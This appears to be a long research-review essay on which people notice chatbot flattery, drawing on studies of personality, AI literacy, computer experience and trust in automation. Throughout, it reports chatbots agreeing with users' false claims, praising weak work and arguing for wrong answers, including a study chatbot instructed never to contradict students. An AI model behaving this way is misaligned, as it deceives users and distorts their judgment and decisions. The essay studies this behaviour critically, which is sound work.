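The scale has 27 questions, which people answer from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The questions include whether other people's moods affect them and whether they need to withdraw to somewhere like a darkened room on busy days. Most are about being overwhelmed, but six are about noticing subtleties and responding to beauty. Some researchers score these six separately as the positive side of the trait.

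The separate scoring mattered in *An investigation testing the perceptual advantage of Sensory Processing Sensitivity* (Williams and Blagrove, 2024). The researchers showed 222 adults 60 images for 1.5 seconds each. Forty-five contained a word under visual noise, like the static on an old television, and 15 contained only noise. Participants said whether they had seen a word and, if so, tried to name it. The table shows how well each score predicted d′, here the ability to tell words from noise. It also gives the closest match among the Big Five, the broad traits that personality psychologists use most: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood).

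| Score | Questions | Correlation with d′ | Closest Big Five trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scale | 27 | 0.09 | Neuroticism (0.54) |
| Negative side | 19 | 0.04 | Neuroticism (0.59) |
| Positive side | 6 | 0.23 | Openness (0.61) |

Only the positive side predicted d′. A correlation of 0.23 means that about 57% of people with above-average scores on those six questions would be above average at the task, compared with 43% of the rest. The whole-scale score almost matched the negative side (r = 0.97), so people who score as highly sensitive on the full scale are mainly people who are easily overwhelmed, a trait that did not predict seeing the words. A chatbot study that used only the total score could miss what the six questions measure.

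The advantage appeared at the two noisier levels but not at the easiest one. This is promising because people should differ most in whether they notice flattery that is visible but easy to miss.

It is less clear that the high scorers saw better. Participants claimed to see a word in only 0.6% of the noise-only images, or about 20 false alarms in the whole study, so at least nine in ten participants made none. With so few false alarms, someone who says "yes" a little more readily gets more hits without a visible increase in false alarms, which raises their d′. However, the high scorers also named more of the words correctly, which takes more than a habit of saying yes.

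Williams and Blagrove review earlier experiments with words hidden in sound, which had mixed results. In one, people with high total scores heard more of the real words without imagining more false ones. In another, the total score didn't predict performance, but a subscale similar to the six positive questions predicted detecting a voice, though not making out what it said.

Some psychologists doubt that the trait is distinct from those already known. In 2021 Hellwig and Roth found a correlation of nearly one between the trait's positive side and openness, after correcting for measurement error, and concluded that the evidence for a separate trait was weak. In the word experiment, the positive side still predicted d′ once the analysis included openness, neuroticism and extraversion, and openness no longer did. But the negative and positive sides together added only 3.6 percentage points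 to the variance explained. When two questionnaires overlap this much, the one slightly more correlated with the outcome tends to come out as the predictor in a regression, so one study isn't enough to tell whether the trait is separate from openness.

The scale also relies on people to describe how perceptive they are, and they can be wrong. Extraverts in the experiment were no better than others at telling words from noise, but they were more confident when they named the wrong word (r = 0.26). Someone who takes pride in noticing subtle things may report more flattery simply because a researcher has asked about it.

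### From hidden words to flattering ones

This experiment applies to chatbots only if people who see faint words also read social cues well, if that skill works on text, and if they then judge what they notice to be insincere.

Studies disagree on whether sensitivity predicts skill at recognising emotions once other personality traits are taken into account. Hellwig and Roth found that the Big Five fully explained sensitive people's skill. Tabak and colleagues (2022) found that both the positive and negative sides of sensitivity predicted this skill beyond neuroticism, agreeableness and extraversion, but only the negative side did once they added openness. In the word experiment, only the positive side predicted who saw faint words. If both results hold, seeing faint words and recognising emotions are linked to different parts of the sensitivity questionnaire.

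Extending the argument to text is even harder. Ruth can easily read the word "powerful" on her screen, so a low perceptual threshold gives her no advantage. Defenders of the trait could answer that the Arons located it in how the brain interprets sensory information, not in the eyes and ears. A sensitive Ruth might therefore dwell on how oddly that word fits her three angry pages. But this makes the prediction almost the same as the one for need for cognition, and detecting faint words in static is then poor evidence for it. Sensitivity also wouldn't help her notice that the reply leaves out the flatmate, because a missing sentence is not a stimulus.

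Emotion-reading tests also tend to rely on faces. A common one shows 36 photographs of people's eyes and asks what each person feels. Suriano, Fabio and Plebe, in *Theory of Mind and Social Anxiety in Emotional Attachment to AI Chatbots*, gave it to 286 young Italians who used ChatGPT at least once a week. Those who did better were slightly less attached to the chatbot (r = −0.20), and those with more autistic traits were slightly more attached (r = 0.18). Social anxiety made no difference. The study measured affection for ChatGPT, not whether participants thought it was flattering them, so it doesn't show that people who understand emotions are harder to charm. Another possible explanation is that people who find faces hard to read like a conversation partner without one.

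A reader who notices a chatbot's warm phrasing still has to interpret it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* reports, as a concern, that readers who found a chatbot more sycophantic also tended to find it more empathetic. A sensitive person might notice the encouragement sooner than others and conclude that the chatbot is kind.

Sensitive people might also want flattery more. According to one theory that Williams and Blagrove discuss, they experience bad surroundings as worse than others do and good ones as better. Praise would then please them more, and criticism would hurt them more. If so, a sensitive Ruth could be better at noticing flattery and also more attached to the chatbot that flatters her. A study that measured only trust might find no effect of the trait because the two tendencies cancelled out.

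The chain is therefore weak. If each of its three steps had a correlation of 0.3, which is generous, and the trait were linked to noticing flattery in no other way, the correlation between the trait and noticing flattery would be about 0.027. A study would need nearly 11,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Sensitive people may still be good at noticing flattery, but the word experiment gives very little reason to expect it.

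### Three experiments on who gives in

For people whom a chatbot was actually flattering, the most detailed analysis of traits comes from Cheng and colleagues, who ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. (Preregistered means that the researchers filed their plans before collecting the data.)

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from Reddit, where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In one dispute, a man announces his wife's pregnancy to his family at Christmas, in the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. Participants then read a reply that either took the poster's side or said the poster was wrong. In one of these experiments, the researchers also varied the tone of the reply, and in the other they varied whether they told participants it came from an AI or a person. In the third experiment,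 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns.

The table shows how far the flattering version moved people's answers, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
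| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on belief and on making amends were smaller when people considered their own conflicts, presumably because they already had firm views about them. The flattery also affected the messages participants drafted to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

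Neither a friendly tone nor the supposed source changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants trusted the same words less when they believed an AI had written them, but the flattery swayed them just as much. General distrust of AI advice evidently doesn't protect people from flattery by itself.

These figures probably overstate the effect of flattery, because the researchers compared the flattering chatbot with one that condemned the user. They did not include a neutral version because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people contrite. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* supports this with a study of 1,099 people. Users of a flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no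 less, than users of a neutral chatbot did, at least after a single conversation.

Fortune (2026) reported that participants rated flattering and candid replies as about equally objective. That overstates the evidence, which is only that their written comments mentioned objectivity a similar number of times for both kinds of reply.

In the experiment that varied the source, Cheng and colleagues also asked participants to rate the adviser's objectivity. Among those who rated it more objective, flattery did more to raise their belief that they were right and to lower their willingness to make amends. This is the closest the experiments come to showing that seeing through an adviser protects people. But participants gave these ratings after reading the reply. Those it had persuaded, whether that they were right or that they were wrong, would naturally rate the adviser as objective, which would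 produce the same pattern even if seeing through flattery protected nobody.

### Did any trait make a difference?

The researchers also gave participants a ten-question Big Five test and asked about their age, gender, race, attitudes to AI, and how many AI models they knew and used. With this data, they could check for moderators, which are variables that make an effect larger or smaller. For example, neuroticism would be a moderator if flattery raised trust by a full point in anxious people and not at all in calm ones.

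After the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, no trait moderated the effect of flattery on participants' opinions of the chatbot (quality, trust and willingness to return). For participants' belief that they were right and their willingness to make amends, one interaction remained significant. In the experiment that varied the tone, a flattering reply increased people's certainty that they were right by about 0.3 points more for each additional point on the scale of favourable attitudes to AI. The live chat did not reproduce this.

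In an earlier version of their paper, which covers the tone experiment and the live chat, Cheng and colleagues list all 12 interactions that passed the usual 5% threshold before correction. Their correction implies about 260 tests, about 13 of which would pass that threshold by chance alone. As a group, then, the traits moderated the effects of flattery no more than would be expected by chance.

Attitude to AI may be an exception, because one of its effects appeared twice. The more people liked AI, the more flattery reduced their willingness to make amends, by an extra 0.21 points per point of attitude in the tone experiment and 0.20 in the live chat. Neither result was statistically significant on its own after correction, but taken together they are about 3.7 standard errors from zero, which would be unlikely by chance alone.

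This still doesn't show that people who like AI are especially susceptible to flattery. Both chatbots gave a verdict, and people who think well of AI may give more weight to whatever it tells them. The live-chat figures suggest this, since a favourable attitude to AI was linked to willingness to make amends mainly among people whom the chatbot had criticised. Each extra point of attitude went with roughly 0.26 points more willingness in that group, but only about 0.06 among people whom the chatbot had flattered. Participants also described their attitudes after the experiment, when a pleasant or unpleasant chat could already have changed them.

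Neither neuroticism nor openness moderated any of the six outcomes in these two experiments, even before correction. Those are the Big Five traits closest to sensory-processing sensitivity, so this is weak evidence against the idea that sensitive people are especially easy or hard to sway.

### What the missing moderators mean

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to flattery. The data support this if it means that flattery works on more than a narrow type of person. The average shift in the live chat was a full point, which would be hard to produce if nearly all of it came from, say, the most anxious tenth of the sample. A difference that large would also have shown up in the tests.

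The live chat experiment could easily have missed smaller differences. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that, after the correction for multiple tests, it would more often than not have missed a trait that nearly doubled the effect of flattery. With such a trait, people one standard deviation below average would become surer of themselves by 0.7 points, and people one standard deviation above average by 1.35. The experiment was even less able to detect differences in trust, because the average effect on trust was smaller. The personality test also had only ten questions, two per trait, and such noisy measurement makes real differences between people harder to detect.

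These experiments also test susceptibility, which is not the opposite of noticing. Ruth could recognise that the chatbot is flattering her and still come away surer that she was right to stop paying. Her flatmate might notice nothing and remain unmoved because she had already made up her mind. If noticing does little to stop the influence, a trait could double people's d′ for flattery and never appear in a table of moderators. Participants never had to say whether the chatbot was flattering them, so we can't tell from these experiments which of them noticed the flattery.

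### Agreeable, narcissistic and lonely users

Some traits did predict how people felt about the chatbot, whichever version they got. Agreeable people, who tend to be trusting and cooperative, rated both versions higher in quality and were more willing to return to either. People with a favourable attitude to AI trusted both more. In the live chat, each extra point on the attitude scale was associated with 0.37 points more trust in the chatbot's capability, while flattery added 0.30 in the same analysis. A user's general opinion of AI is therefore at least as useful for predicting their trust in a chatbot as knowing whether the chatbot flatters.

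Agreeable people are presumably slow to accuse anyone of flattery, including a machine. That would give them a high threshold for calling something flattery without making them worse at telling it from candour. This seems to be untested, but they don't seem to be more susceptible to flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day. Neither agreeableness nor prior trust in AI advice moderated any of the main outcomes. This study may be a better guide than one of a single chat, because it compared the flattering chatbot with a neutral one.

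Narcissism seems an obvious trait to study because narcissists crave admiration and chatbots can supply it endlessly. The Next Web's *Narcissism, Machiavellianism, and the people who lean hardest on AI* describes a survey of 677 adult users by Kağan Kırcaburun, a researcher at Düzce University in Turkey. Of four "dark" traits, narcissism most consistently predicted problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts daily life. Among women, a concern with status accounted for the whole link. But the survey was conducted only once, relied on self-reports, and included few people with a serious problem. It also didn't measure flattery, so narcissists may use chatbots heavily for some other reason, such as getting answers without deferring to anyone.

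*Reflecting the Self*, a paper on older adults and socially assistive robots, assumes that an attentive robot satisfies narcissistic users' wish to be admired, while a cold one threatens their ego and makes them defensive. If the same is true of chatbots, narcissism should matter most when the chatbot is candid. Narcissistic users might also be less likely to notice flattery, because people who believe they are exceptional have little reason to find lavish praise excessive, much like the confident writer who agrees that a dull letter is powerful. An experiment like the live chat could easily test both predictions by adding a short narcissism questionnaire.

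A better-known study of loneliness is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with nearly a thousand people. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and The Next Web adds that this was strongest in people who were lonely at the start. However, the researchers did not control how much anyone used the chatbot. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) notes that the conditions they did assign made no significant difference, and that loneliness was linked to voluntary use. Lonely people may turn to chatbots more, which alone would produce much of the pattern.

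The three-week experiment is more informative about flattery. People who had the flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real social life than those who had the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). The effects on the main outcomes, including the choice between chatbot and friends, were no larger among participants with weaker social ties. They should have been larger if lonely people especially wanted validation. Weak ties differ somewhat from loneliness, since a person can have many friends and feel alone, but the two overlap enough to make this a fair test.

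Liking validation may be too common to distinguish any one type of person. When 500 people in another experiment from the same paper tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one, often because they felt it understood them best. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* found that some Reddit users recognised ChatGPT's flattery but still valued it as a kind of therapy. In the experiment, people who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice, so the choice may depend less on personality than on whether someone wants comfort or a second opinion.

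## AI literacy, experience and subject knowledge

If personality is a weak predictor of who notices flattery, knowledge may be a better one. But several kinds of knowledge could matter. Ruth might understand how chatbots work and fail, which is the core of AI literacy. She might have used one every day for years. Or she might know nothing about computers but a great deal about tenancy law. Each kind of knowledge would help her see something different in the chatbot's reply.

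| What Ruth has | What she might know | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Developers train chatbots partly on users' approval | The chatbot's agreement is weak evidence that she is right |
| Experience | The chatbot called her last five letters powerful too | The compliment means little |
| Subject knowledge | A late repair doesn't entitle her to stop paying rent | The sentence about the law is false |

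Only subject knowledge lets her see directly that agreement or praise is unearned. She has to know the law to see that she is wrong about it, or be able to judge a letter to see that it is poor. The fact about training in the first row gives her a reason to doubt the whole reply, including the good advice about the missing date.

General doubt of this kind changes a person's threshold but not their sensitivity. Reader C, from the earlier example, flagged 50% of the flattering replies and 5% of the candid ones. Suppose C learns that chatbots flatter a lot and moves to a neutral threshold (c = 0), with the same d′ of 1.64. C would then flag 79% of the flattering replies, but would also wrongly flag 21% of the candid ones, about four times as many as before.

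More specific AI knowledge could improve people's ability to tell flattery from other answers (d′). Someone who knows that chatbots often give in when a user objects can be warier of the answer after an objection and more trusting of the one before it. Experience could teach the same thing. AI literacy and experience can therefore help people notice flattery, but they work through clues and checks, whereas a tenancy lawyer can recognise a false claim about tenancy law just by reading it.

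Subject knowledge doesn't help people notice flattery when that knowledge is wrong. A lawyer who remembers an old version of the rent law would think the chatbot was right to agree, and would probably be harder to correct than Ruth.

### Rating your own literacy or taking a test

Some researchers measure AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves, for example on how well they could explain what a language model does. Others test people with questions that have right and wrong answers.

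Self-report scales and objective tests can rank people quite differently. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which presents an objective test, notes that many existing scales rely on self-report. It cites research showing that people's perceived knowledge often correlates weakly, or not at all, with their actual knowledge, and that the same is true of AI literacy. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, also describe a mismatch between self-reported and objective measures.

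Self-ratings are a problem for research on flattery because they partly measure confidence. A confident person may claim to know a lot about AI and to be good at spotting flattery. A survey could then find a strong link between literacy and noticing flattery even if confident people were no better at noticing it than anyone else.

Tests avoid this problem, but they may cover the wrong things. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) developed a 25-question test for *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that covers technical concepts, good practice, regulation and where companies use algorithms. Somebody could do very well on such a test without having heard that training for approval can make chatbots agreeable.

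### Novices and an agreeable chatbot

*Invisible Saboteurs* is the study that comes closest to connecting knowledge with noticing flattery. Its 24 participants were undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. They averaged about three correct answers on a five-question screening quiz.

Each student had to repair two programs that train a computer model to make predictions, such as which people have a high income. The researchers had planted four errors in each. In the income data, for example, one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, which makes it easy for a model to neglect the smaller group. The students wrote down their theories about what was wrong, then worked on each program for 10 to 15 minutes with one of two chatbots.

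Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Another model read each question and gave the chatbot a list of the student's likely misconceptions. The less sycophantic chatbot tended to correct these without being told to. The more sycophantic one was instructed to affirm the student's beliefs, even flawed ones, and never to contradict them. The researchers wanted the chatbots to differ in how much they agreed with students, not in how much they complimented them. On trial questions that contained a misconception, a language model judge rated the more sycophantic chatbot as more validating in 90% of comparisons. On open-ended questions, the two didn't differ significantly.

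With the sycophantic chatbot, the students achieved on average 5% of the improvement that the researchers' own corrected program achieved, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. With the other chatbot, they achieved 49%.

The students' beliefs help explain the gap. Before and after each chat, students rated their confidence in 12 statements about the program, from −100 (surely false) to 100 (surely true). Only the less sycophantic chatbot significantly improved beliefs that had been wrong, and neither chatbot made much difference to beliefs that had been right. Students ended up with about the same number of correct beliefs with both, so the less sycophantic chatbot mostly changed how strongly they held their views.

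Students followed the two chatbots about equally often, but with the sycophantic one they spent significantly more of their time making mistaken changes to the program on the chatbot's advice (over-reliance). One student who did this said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

Twelve of the 24 students noticed no difference between the chatbots. Five mentioned differences such as formatting, tone or depth of explanation. The other seven described something related to sycophancy, for example that one chatbot had reinforced their ideas or offered no alternatives. Students rated the two about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. But they rated the less sycophantic one significantly higher for helping them consider other ideas, so a few more of them may have sensed a difference than could describe it.

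Several students noticed that the answers differed but attributed this to their own prompts. One thought the session with the sycophantic chatbot had gone worse because of their own uninformed questions. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked an open question. The logs don't support this, since the share of questions containing a misconception was about the same with both chatbots.

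Still, these students' explanation was half right. A sycophantic chatbot's answer does depend on what the user puts into the question. If Ruth writes that the law is on her side, she gets a different answer than if she asks what the law is. The students concluded that they should have asked better questions, but they could also have concluded that the answers deserved less trust. In the sequence from cue to reliance, they noticed the cue but went wrong at the attribution step.

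People who lack subject knowledge can also mistake candour for error. One student was sure that a model wasn't overfitting (memorising its training examples instead of learning general patterns) because it used only six pieces of information about each person. Overfitting was one of the four planted errors, and the less sycophantic chatbot told the student directly that they were wrong. The student ignored the correction and later rated the chatbot as unreliable, partly because it had said that overfitting might be the problem.

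The researchers found that neither knowledge of machine learning nor frequent chatbot use predicted who noticed the sycophancy. This tells us almost nothing, because they used five predictors to explain only seven cases of noticing. Taken literally, one of their estimates would mean that frequent use changes the odds of noticing by a factor of about 7,000, a sure sign of too little data. The study shows that novices can easily miss agreement that comes without compliments, but it included no experts, so we can't tell from it how many of them would notice.

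The sycophancy seemed to harm frequent chatbot users less. It lowered the accuracy of their beliefs by about 4 points on the confidence scale, compared with about 22 points for other students. This difference is only about twice its standard error. The analysis also had no separate term for frequent use, so it can't distinguish students who resist sycophancy from students who learn more from any chatbot. If the protection is real, it apparently doesn't depend on being able to describe the flattery. Perhaps frequent users have learned not to become much more confident when a chatbot agrees with them.

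### Experience with computers

An experiment by Daniel Johnson and his colleagues in Australia found that experienced computer users were easier to flatter than inexperienced ones. Most people would expect the opposite, because they assume that someone who has spent years with computers thinks of them as tools. An informal survey by the same researchers found this expectation.

*Experience as a moderator of the media equation* (Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, 2004) studied how people with more and less computer experience respond to flattery from a computer. The "media equation" is the idea that people treat computers much as they treat other people, and *Silicon sycophants* had tested it with flattery a few years before. According to a summary in *The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007), only the experienced participants reacted to the computer's flattery as people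 react to flattery from each other. They tended to believe that the computer spoke the truth, felt better after being flattered, and judged the computer's performance more favourably.

Johnson and Gardner's explanation is that practice makes people less attentive. An experienced computer user may work without thinking, much as an experienced driver changes gear. When a computer uses words and takes turns in a conversation, an inattentive user responds to these human cues out of habit. Beginners have to concentrate on the machine, so they are less likely to forget what it is. This fits the finding that people who were busy with a second task became less suspicious of a flattering computer, although in that case the extra work, rather than long practice, took up their attention.

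*Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) describes a later experiment in which sixty students rated passages of text and ranked items for surviving in a desert, and a computer then gave its own ratings and rankings. Students worked alone, in a team of people, or in a team that supposedly included the computers. They were classed as experienced if they rated their computer experience above 6 on a nine-point scale. Experienced students rated the quality of the computer's information at 6.1 when they worked alone but 4.6 when the computer was a teammate. They also followed its suggestions less. Less experienced students rated the information at 5.5 when they worked alone and 6.0 when the computer was a teammate, and no difference between the conditions was significant for this group.

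Johnson and Gardner had predicted that experienced students would warm to a computer teammate. They suggest that the students instead treated it as a group member who let the group down. If that is right, experience strengthens people's social reactions to computers, whether friendly or hostile. An experienced user might enjoy a chatbot's praise more than a beginner does, but also take more offence when the praise is irritating. However, the study had only 28 experienced students across three conditions, and the researchers proposed this interpretation after seeing the results. They also say that very little evidence links experience to social responses.

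None of this measured whether people noticed flattery. The closest measure was whether they believed the computer told the truth, since someone who believes a compliment has presumably not dismissed it as flattery. But a person can recognise flattery and still enjoy it.

These results also may not apply to people who use chatbots daily. Experience in 2004 meant using things like word processors and websites, which seldom complimented their users. Daily chatbot users have received many compliments, and some have caught the chatbot being wrong. In the interviews for *Invisible Saboteurs*, three students said they associated an upbeat, agreeable tone with poor answers, and one of them would prefer a rude chatbot.

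People can learn this from experience only if they find out that a flattering answer was wrong. Ruth will learn that the chatbot misled her about the rent if her landlord takes her to court. She may never learn that her letter was dull, because her landlord is unlikely to tell her. Long-term users should therefore learn more about false agreement on factual questions than about empty praise. A rule based on tone would also miss the agreement that harmed the students most, because it came without compliments.

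### Literacy and confidence

Two lines of research suggest what AI literacy does to people's attitudes, though neither used a flattering chatbot.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about four points. People with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately. Those with more technical knowledge of AI, in particular, were more confident but less precise in their judgments.

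Aalto University's news release on the published research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, describes two experiments with some 500 participants, half of whom used AI. The researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, so participants had a reason to judge themselves carefully. If people rate their own AI literacy, as most questionnaires ask them to, the link between AI literacy and overconfidence may arise because those who overrate their knowledge of AI also overrate their logic. Testing people's knowledge of AI would show whether knowledge itself goes with overconfidence.

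This finding concerns self-assessment, which is a different skill from noticing flattery. Ruth could be very bad at judging her own letter and still notice that the chatbot is flattering her. But the two skills probably overlap when the flattery is about the user's own work, because Ruth needs a fair idea of how good her letter is to see that "powerful" is too much.

Tully and colleagues instead studied how much people want to use AI. They first asked several groups whether people who know more about AI would want to use it more, and 64% to 74% of each group said yes. Their studies mostly found the reverse. In one, 234 undergraduates took the 25-question test and then said how much of four writing assignments they would leave to a chatbot. Those with lower scores would leave more. In another study, of 1,006 Americans, those with lower scores were more inclined to prefer AI over a person for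 a set of tasks. Converted into correlations, the published results for individuals range from about −0.07 to −0.32, so the link is real but mostly modest.

The researchers attribute this pattern to a sense of magic. When AI does something that seems to need human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny, people who don't understand how it works are more likely to be awed. Those who know about training data and pattern matching are less impressed. As this explanation predicts, the last of the studies found that for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, it was people with higher literacy who preferred AI.

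Being receptive to AI differs from trusting it, and differs even more from noticing its flattery. In one of the studies, people with lower AI literacy were more interested in using AI than other people were, even though they thought it less capable and feared it more. The results may also apply less to chatbots than to AI in general. In a survey of 401 people, those with lower literacy scores reported using AI tools more often, but the same data show no significant link between literacy and the use of text tools such as ChatGPT after adjusting for age and other demographics.

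If the explanation in terms of magic is right, AI literacy might help Ruth resist a compliment but make her more likely to accept false agreement, which is the more dangerous of the two. Being moved by a letter seems to need human qualities, so a literate Ruth might discount the word "powerful" because she knows that no one was moved. Looking up the rent law seems like a job for a machine, so she might trust the chatbot more on that point than a less literate person would. Nobody seems to have tested this.

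### Does literacy sharpen noticing?

One view is that people who understand AI systems catch flattery that others miss, because they know that training can favour agreement and they recognise the signs. Another is that understanding and long use make people comfortable with AI and sure of themselves, so they notice no more than anyone else.

Only *Invisible Saboteurs* measured noticing, and it was too small to favour either view. It measured experience and subject knowledge, but not AI literacy itself. The research on computer flattery measured how people responded to flattery, Fernandes and colleagues measured self-assessment, and Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI, which is closer to reliance. None of these other studies shows who can notice a chatbot's flattery, though people often cite such findings as if they did.

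These studies offer indirect evidence that somewhat supports the view that familiarity makes people more confident but no better at noticing flattery. The experienced computer users believed the flattery more, and the more literate participants judged their own work less accurately. Tully and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since their more literate participants were less easily impressed. But being hard to impress is a general attitude that would make someone readier to call any reply flattery, and there is no evidence yet that it helps them tell flattering replies from candid ones.

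In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, knowing and using more AI models didn't reliably protect people from the influence of flattery. But participants reported their own familiarity with AI, which mostly reflects exposure, so a good test of knowledge about sycophancy might still identify people who are harder to sway.

Experts probably catch more false agreement than novices, though this expectation rests more on logic than on data. One student in *Invisible Saboteurs* said that wrong information is easy to identify for people who know the field well, and reported not really being able to tell in the experiment. We don't know how much more experts catch, or whether they stay alert when the chatbot agrees with a long-held opinion of theirs.

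Researchers could separate the three kinds of knowledge by having each person judge replies on two subjects, one they know well and one they don't. A short quiz on each subject would confirm this. Because the same person judges both sets, their AI literacy, experience and general suspicion stay the same, so any difference in d′ must come mainly from the subject. Comparing people with different scores on an AI test would show whether literacy helps people detect flattery on the unfamiliar subject, where users need the help.

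### What a literate user would look for

Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that language models should be called "complacent" rather than "sycophantic". A sycophant flatters to gain something, and even the original Greek *sykophantes*, an informer who often accused people falsely, acted for a purpose. Germani and Spitale argue that a language model has no interests and seeks no advantage, so it can't be a sycophant. They call it complacent because it tends to let the user's claims stand, and they trace this tendency to training data, reward signals and design that favour agreement over correction. Developers may be sycophantic if they exploit this tendency to keep users comfortable, but they may also mean well and produce a complacent model by accident.

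The argument is useful because a user who thinks of a chatbot as complacent will check whether it has left out a correction it should have made, rather than look for motives or an ingratiating manner.

"Complacency" has problems too. Like sycophancy, it is a human state, and research on automation already uses the word for operators who stop checking their machines. It also fits agreement better than praise, since a system that merely lets things pass would not volunteer that Ruth's letter is powerful. Researchers usually define AI sycophancy by the replies, without assuming any motive, so the word "sycophancy" misleads them less than it might mislead users.

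Germani and Spitale advise users to examine their own questions. Asking "Is X true or false?" leaves more room for a correction than "Explain why X is true", which asks for agreement. People often don't realise that their question already contains the answer they prefer, and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs) makes the resulting agreement feel like independent support. This kind of literacy is about understanding how the user's own words shape the reply, which is different from knowing how a neural network works.

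AI literacy could partly make up for missing subject knowledge. Suppose Ruth, a tenant, tells a chatbot that the law lets her stop paying rent because a repair is a week late, and the chatbot agrees. In a new conversation, she could ask whether a tenant in her area may withhold rent in that situation. If the answer changes, the contradiction is a sign that the chatbot was flattering her. If it stays the same, she learns less, because the chatbot may be wrong both times.

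Germani and Spitale don't test their argument experimentally, so it is still unknown whether people who understand this notice more flattery. But believing the opposite clearly leaves people exposed to flattery. One student in *Invisible Saboteurs* relied on chatbots more than on teachers and assumed that "if I'm wrong, the [chatbot] should correct me". Anyone who assumes this will think they are right whenever the chatbot doesn't correct them.

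## How trust should change once flattery is noticed

Suppose Ruth has realised that her chatbot agrees with her too readily. She still has to decide how much to believe its next answer. Simple arithmetic shows that believing everything it writes a little less is the wrong correction. The terms for describing a better correction come from research on older machines, such as autopilots, alarms and factory controls.

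### Misuse, disuse and trust in parts of a system

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. People misuse a machine when they rely on it too much, and disuse it when they neglect what it could do for them. Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a task without considering how this affects the people who work with the machine. A company that tunes a chatbot for users' approval without considering the effect on their judgement arguably abuses automation.

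*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. But operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Besides good calibration, the overall match between trust and reliability, Lee and See ask for resolution and specificity. Resolution means that differences in trust reflect differences in capability. If someone trusts a superb system only slightly more than a dreadful one, their trust has poor resolution. Specificity means that people trust particular functions at particular times, not just the system as a whole. Ruth's trust would be specific if she believed the chatbot's remark about the missing date but ignored its compliments, or if she trusted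 its first answer about the rent more than the one it gave after she objected.

In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Limiting distrust in this way is probably harder with a chatbot, because its candid and flattering answers appear in the same window and in the same tone.

Trust can also rest on different kinds of information, which Lee and See divide into a system's performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Ruth could see the flattery as random mistakes, as a result of how developers train chatbots, or as a sign that the company wants to keep her as a customer. If she thinks the mistakes are random, she has reason to doubt everything the chatbot says, but if she understands the training, she knows to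 be most doubtful of replies that agree with her.

If she blames the company's motives, her distrust may last longer. Kox (2025) describes an experiment in which people went on a simulated military mission with a virtual human or robot partner that led them into danger. When the partner explained that it had failed to detect the threat, people's trust in its ability, benevolence and integrity recovered. When it explained that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk, only their trust in its ability recovered. The partners didn't flatter anyone, but users who think a company chose to make its chatbot flattering may be similarly slow to forgive.

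Hoff and Bashir's 2015 framework sorts trust by where it comes from. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak et al., 2017) calls it the most detailed framework on how context affects trust. Dispositional trust depends on traits of the person, such as age or culture, situational trust depends on the task and its context, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. Noticing flattery should change Ruth's learned trust in this chatbot, but it gives her little reason to become more suspicious of machines in general.

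Trusting people aren't necessarily careless. In one experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, compared with 19% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but they say this needs more research.

Learned trust also depends on feedback, which chatbot users seldom get. Jones and colleagues told some participants that their chatbot had argued for a false answer four rounds in a row. The chatbot still persuaded these participants 61% of the time when they had been unsure of their own answers. The rate fell to 21%, not significantly above chance, only when they had been very confident.

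### Expecting a machine to be perfect

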